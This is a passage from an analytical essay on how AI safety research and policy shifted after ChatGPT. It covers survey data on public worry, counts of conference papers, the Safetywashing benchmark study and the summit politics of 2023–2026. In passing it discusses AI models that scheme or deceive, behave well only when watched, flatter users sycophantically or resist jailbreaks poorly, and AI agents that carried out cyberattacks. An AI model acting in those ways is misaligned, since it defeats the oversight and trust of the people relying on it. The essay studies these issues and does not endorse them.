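| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, both effects on existential harm and the +0.18 in the second row remained statistically significant. The headlines therefore made people somewhat more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate harms too. People in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

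The −0.42 is the only result that fits the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051). The larger June study did not reproduce it. But that study included no Britons, and each participant rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits together, whereas in May each person rated only one statement of each kind. These differences might explain part of the discrepancy, though chance seems more likely.

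This is good evidence against a simple psychological version of the distraction claim, in which a person frightened of one risk stops worrying about others. It can't show what happened to funding or legislation. A survey participant can worry more about every risk at once, but a foundation that doubles one grant has to find the money somewhere, and a parliament has limited time for AI bills. Participants also read just five headlines, in 2024, when even the control group had lived through a year of real warnings about extinction.

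*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim is untrue. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

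Conference papers offer some evidence that expertise in safety mostly grew alongside expertise in ethics, not at its expense. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Ethics papers, on subjects such as discrimination and privacy, stayed between 5% and 7%, and their number rose from 318 to 1,213. Ethics did lose some of its share at the mainstream technical conferences, falling to 4.2% in 2025.

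That wouldn't satisfy Silva and Oduro, because they think racism against Black people is itself catastrophic and belongs in AI safety. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers they found mention race, and none names Black communities. About 11% of the safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

Part of this follows from their definitions, which usually classify work on social bias as ethics. They acknowledge that, so they also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focused on race, and found only three that described racial harm as a safety problem. This could be a harmless division of labour, in which ethics researchers study racism and safety researchers study other things. But it does harm if companies and governments act only on what researchers call safety.

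### Offensive chatbots and loss of control

Some people who worry about extinction have the opposite complaint, that chatbots turned "safety" into the job of stopping a product from saying something offensive. They think the priority should be keeping control of AI far more capable than people. Yudkowsky made a mild version of this complaint when he remarked that stopping chatbots from threatening users only looked related to his problem.

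In February 2024, for example, Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures of people. Swoboda and colleagues recount that Sundar Pichai called this "unacceptable" and Google took the feature offline. Politicians with very different politics evidently also care a great deal about what chatbots say. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require its output to reflect "core socialist values", and a 2025 order by President Trump told federal agencies not to buy "woke" models.

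The companies' written safety policies are quite different. The leading developers now publish frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no threshold for discrimination. The exceptions are NVIDIA's framework, which sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

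Other official documents show the same shift. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities its framework tracks. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute that year, it announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. California's 2025 law is about catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

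West's allies and Yudkowsky's each complain that these documents neglect their problem in favour of the other side's, and they can't both be right. The documents give much more attention to loss of control than to discrimination.

The topics researchers work on give the complaint more support. Of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's collection, 944 (43%) were mainly about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), alignment training or safeguards. Only 28 were mainly about control, scheming and deception, dangerous abilities or biological risk. These counts exaggerate the neglect, because each paper could have only one main topic, and much of the work on interpretability or on supervising stronger models is also meant to prevent loss of control. Laboratories and nonprofits also publish a lot of research on scheming without submitting it to these conferences, but 28 papers in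 six years is still very few for the danger that made the field famous.

The best defence of work on chatbot output is that the same methods have more serious uses. A filter that detects insults has much in common with one that detects instructions for making a pathogen. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, which aim to stop a model from guiding someone through making one over weeks or months. But these methods protect people from malicious users, and are much less help against a model that behaves well only while someone is watching.

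Efforts to prevent offensive output have not always helped the people whom critics of present harms want to protect. Some of the papers that Silva and Oduro examined found that toxicity filters and alignment training harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. So someone can think that chatbot companies put too much effort into preventing offensive output and also that they do it badly.

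### Research followed the models

Safety research changed direction after ChatGPT. In 2020, 56% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's collection were about understanding models, and 18% were about attacking, defending or restraining them. By 2025 the shares were about 33% and 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how any rational agent would behave, fell from 18% of the papers to under 1%.

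The collection grew from 34 safety papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, so a topic's percentage could fall even as its number of papers rose. Papers on agent foundations went from six to about eight (0.6% of the 2025 total), while those on understanding models went from 19 to more than 400. Hardly any topic shrank. The percentages changed because newcomers went to work on language models, not because researchers abandoned theory for chatbots.

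| Main topic of safety papers | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2025 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding models | 19 | 417 |
| Attacking, defending or restraining models | 6 | 770 |
| Agent foundations | 6 | 8 |

Another survey found a similar shift over a shorter period. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, identified 14,648 papers that discussed the limitations of language models, out of nearly 250,000 papers from 2022 to early 2025. Preprints, which researchers post before peer review, shifted towards security, alignment and hallucination, while the mix of topics at language-processing conferences stayed fairly stable. Reasoning failures were the most studied limitation throughout, as one would expect whether researchers wanted to improve products or to learn how far to trust them.

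Safety researchers were not the only ones who turned to language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted papers on large language models at ACL, a leading language-processing conference, and found five in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Papers on machine translation, which had been one of the conference's main subjects, peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022. A safety researcher who switched to language models in 2023 was doing what most of her colleagues were doing, and might also have switched if GPT-4, rather than ChatGPT, had been the first language model to impress her.

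Whether this was a distortion depends on what dangerous AI will look like. If it will descend from today's language models, researchers were right to study them, and the mistake was writing so few papers about them early on. Soares could still object that conceptual work has too few people, but his objection would be to where new researchers went, since the few existing theorists didn't leave.

### Safetywashing

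Even research on the right models may not make them safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a model could score better on safety benchmarks just by being more capable. If so, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher "safety" score as safety progress.

They began with 26 chat models and a dozen benchmarks of general ability, covering mathematics, medicine and common sense, among other things. They put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This gave each model *i* a single capability score

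*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ

where *B*ᵢⱼ is its standardised result on benchmark *j* and *v*ⱼ is the weight of that benchmark. The combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between chat models. Ren and colleagues then compared the order of the models by capability with their order on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two orders are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

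| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike in decisions | 33% |
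| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to get round its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge that would help with biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 68% with one another. By that standard, the first four tests in the table are effectively capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly track general ability. The negative correlations are also worrying, because the more capable chat models tended to be more sycophantic and to contain more information that would help someone build a weapon.

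The MT-Bench result is relevant to the old argument about RLHF. If "alignment" means giving answers that people like, better models are more aligned almost by definition, and a company can describe nearly any improvement to its chatbot as alignment work. Christiano's defence of RLHF never depended on such scores, but a company could easily cite them in a press release as evidence of alignment.

The finding comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't tell us whether a particular technique works. If researchers change how they train one model and find that it repeats fewer misconceptions, they may have learned something real, even though larger models also do better on the test. Ren and colleagues considered this use of the test and replied that people soon forget rules about how to use a benchmark. Their example is BBQ, a test of social bias. Its creators made clear that one half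 of it mainly checks whether a model can answer questions correctly, yet Google DeepMind reported results on that half as a safety measure.

"Safetywashing" also used its results to dismiss alignment theory as "counterproductive", which seems a stretch. The fact that TruthfulQA scores track models' general ability is hardly evidence that a theory about deceptive AI is wrong, though it may well be. Several people who worked on the paper are at the Center for AI Safety, which has its own views about what safety research should be.

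Later researchers have used the idea to decide what counts as safety research. Silva and Oduro cite the paper as their reason for leaving general improvements in reliability out of their count. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety research in 2026, using a broader definition, Silva and Oduro's method classified only 27% as safety and nearly two-thirds as reliability or general machine learning. Claims that safety research has boomed therefore need a stated definition, though the number of papers has grown enormously even by the narrow one.

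About 94% of the papers that met the narrow definition relied on automated measurements, so the field depends heavily on the kind of evidence Ren and colleagues warned about. This doesn't mean that half of those papers were capability research presented as safety research, because Ren and colleagues studied well-known benchmarks and not a random sample of what researchers measure.

Ren and colleagues gave three reasons for safetywashing. People assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their work as safety to win grants. ChatGPT's success strengthened the last two, because companies had a larger public to reassure and funders had a reason to spend more on safety.

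### Did the warnings backfire?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei accuses some people who warned about AI of harming their own cause. He says that worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, when "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top". In his view, they sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which made a backlash inevitable. He writes that by 2025 and 2026 AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions, even though real danger was much closer.

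The priorities he considered correct at the time were modest. He wanted companies to take voluntary precautions and governments to pass limited rules, such as transparency laws, while everyone gathered evidence on whether stronger ones were necessary. (By that September the evidence had persuaded him to ask for more.)

The sequence of summits fits well with Amodei's account of a backlash, which he regrets. The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit. Its successor in Paris, in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, and President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI there. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Other people regard the shift as a correction. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* observed that policymakers in Paris had moved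 away from existential risk. It welcomed the change for the time being, on the grounds that other risks were more urgent.

American policy changed in the same direction. After revoking Biden's order, President Trump published a plan in July 2025 for winning the AI race, and in December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His government had not dropped safety entirely, since the July plan included proposals for more research on interpretability and on controlling AI systems.

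However, the timing fits several other explanations equally well. The United States and Britain had both changed governments since Bletchley. Three weeks before the Paris summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and impressive reasoning model, which made falling behind look like the more immediate danger. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris declaration, but a backlash against warnings would not explain one of Britain's complaints, that the declaration didn't deal properly with national security.

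Mowshowitz rejects Amodei's account of the backlash outright. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he attributes it mainly to a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, and also to time passing, because people who hear a warning and don't die tend to conclude it was overblown. He concedes that worried people made mistakes. He had thought the 2023 pause letter was one, and that some proposed laws would have covered models that were too small. But he thinks most of the worried people were extraordinarily restrained, and that nobody hears a warning that is too restrained.

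The politicians' own words support Mowshowitz more than Amodei. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order because it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. That complaint is about regulation and rules on bias, and it doesn't mention prophets of doom. The investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 listed existential risk among the ideas he opposed, along with tech ethics, social responsibility and risk management, so more tactful warnings would probably not have won him over.

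Public concern about AI held steady in Pew's polls while politicians were changing course. Amodei says in a footnote that the public is very concerned about AI compared with policymakers, and that this concern has not yet led to changes in policy. If exaggerated warnings had discredited the whole subject, voters should have become less worried too.

The strongest evidence against his explanation is in his own essay. He complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even Anthropic's "common-sense" proposals, such as limits on chip exports and light regulation, and blames the trillions of dollars a year that AI could earn. Anthropic made these proposals in the sober style he recommends. If they failed because of money, the extreme proposals might have failed for the same reason.

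His account still has some merit. Exaggerated warnings gave opponents of regulation an easy target, and "doomer" became an insult for dismissing moderate proposals along with radical ones. OpenAI's board also dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days. Many people in the industry attributed the dismissal to directors' worries about AI risk, whether or not that was the true reason, and this made the whole AI safety movement look reckless. The warnings probably made the lobbyists' work easier, but the lobbyists would have opposed regulation anyway.

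Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They find that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, people who want strict rules on AI would do better to talk more about the harms on West's side of the argument.

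The alarm of autumn 2026 counts partly against both sides of this dispute. Politicians listened to the new warnings about extinction, so the earlier ones had not permanently discredited the subject. But AI agents had already carried out real cyberattacks, which supports Amodei's view that evidence persuades people better than rhetoric.

### Attention or money?

Public attention and commercial incentives can both pull people away from important problems. Priorities shaped by attention should change with the news, while those shaped by commercial incentives should follow what companies can sell or need to protect, whatever the public is worried about.

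Governments' AI priorities in 2023 seem to have followed public attention. The Bletchley summit came six months after the public statement on extinction risk from AI, and its agenda matched the statement's concerns. By 2025, the pursuit of investment explained governments' priorities better than public attention did, since the public was as worried as before but governments were competing for data centres.

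Public attention doesn't explain well what safety researchers chose to study. Extinction was in the headlines for much of 2023, but the conferences of 2024 and 2025 were full of papers on jailbreaks and on training chatbots to behave, rather than on loss of control. Researchers worked on these problems of the new products partly because companies pay for research that improves what they sell, and partly because it was convenient: they could get access to the products cheaply and measure the results.

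Much of West's criticism is also about money. She called the competition between AI companies "toxic" and a "race to the bottom", and worried that they were releasing products before anyone fully understood them. According to coverage collected by the AI Now Institute, Anthropic's retreat from its safety pledge in February 2026 was also about keeping up with competitors. Talk of extinction had not distracted Anthropic, whose founders discuss it more than almost anyone. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers said the company's agreements stopped staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that wanted to use future dangers as a distraction would have little reason to keep its employees quiet about them.

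The two causes also need different remedies. If attention is the problem, campaigners can choose their words better, and summit organisers can add a second roundtable on discrimination. Neither step would do much if the problem is that companies lose customers when they delay a release. Fixing that requires liability for harm, inspections that apply to every competitor, and funding for researchers who don't depend on the companies. Since ChatGPT, people who worry about biased policing and people who worry about extinction have spent much of their time accusing each other of being a distraction, but both groups could use all three of these measures.
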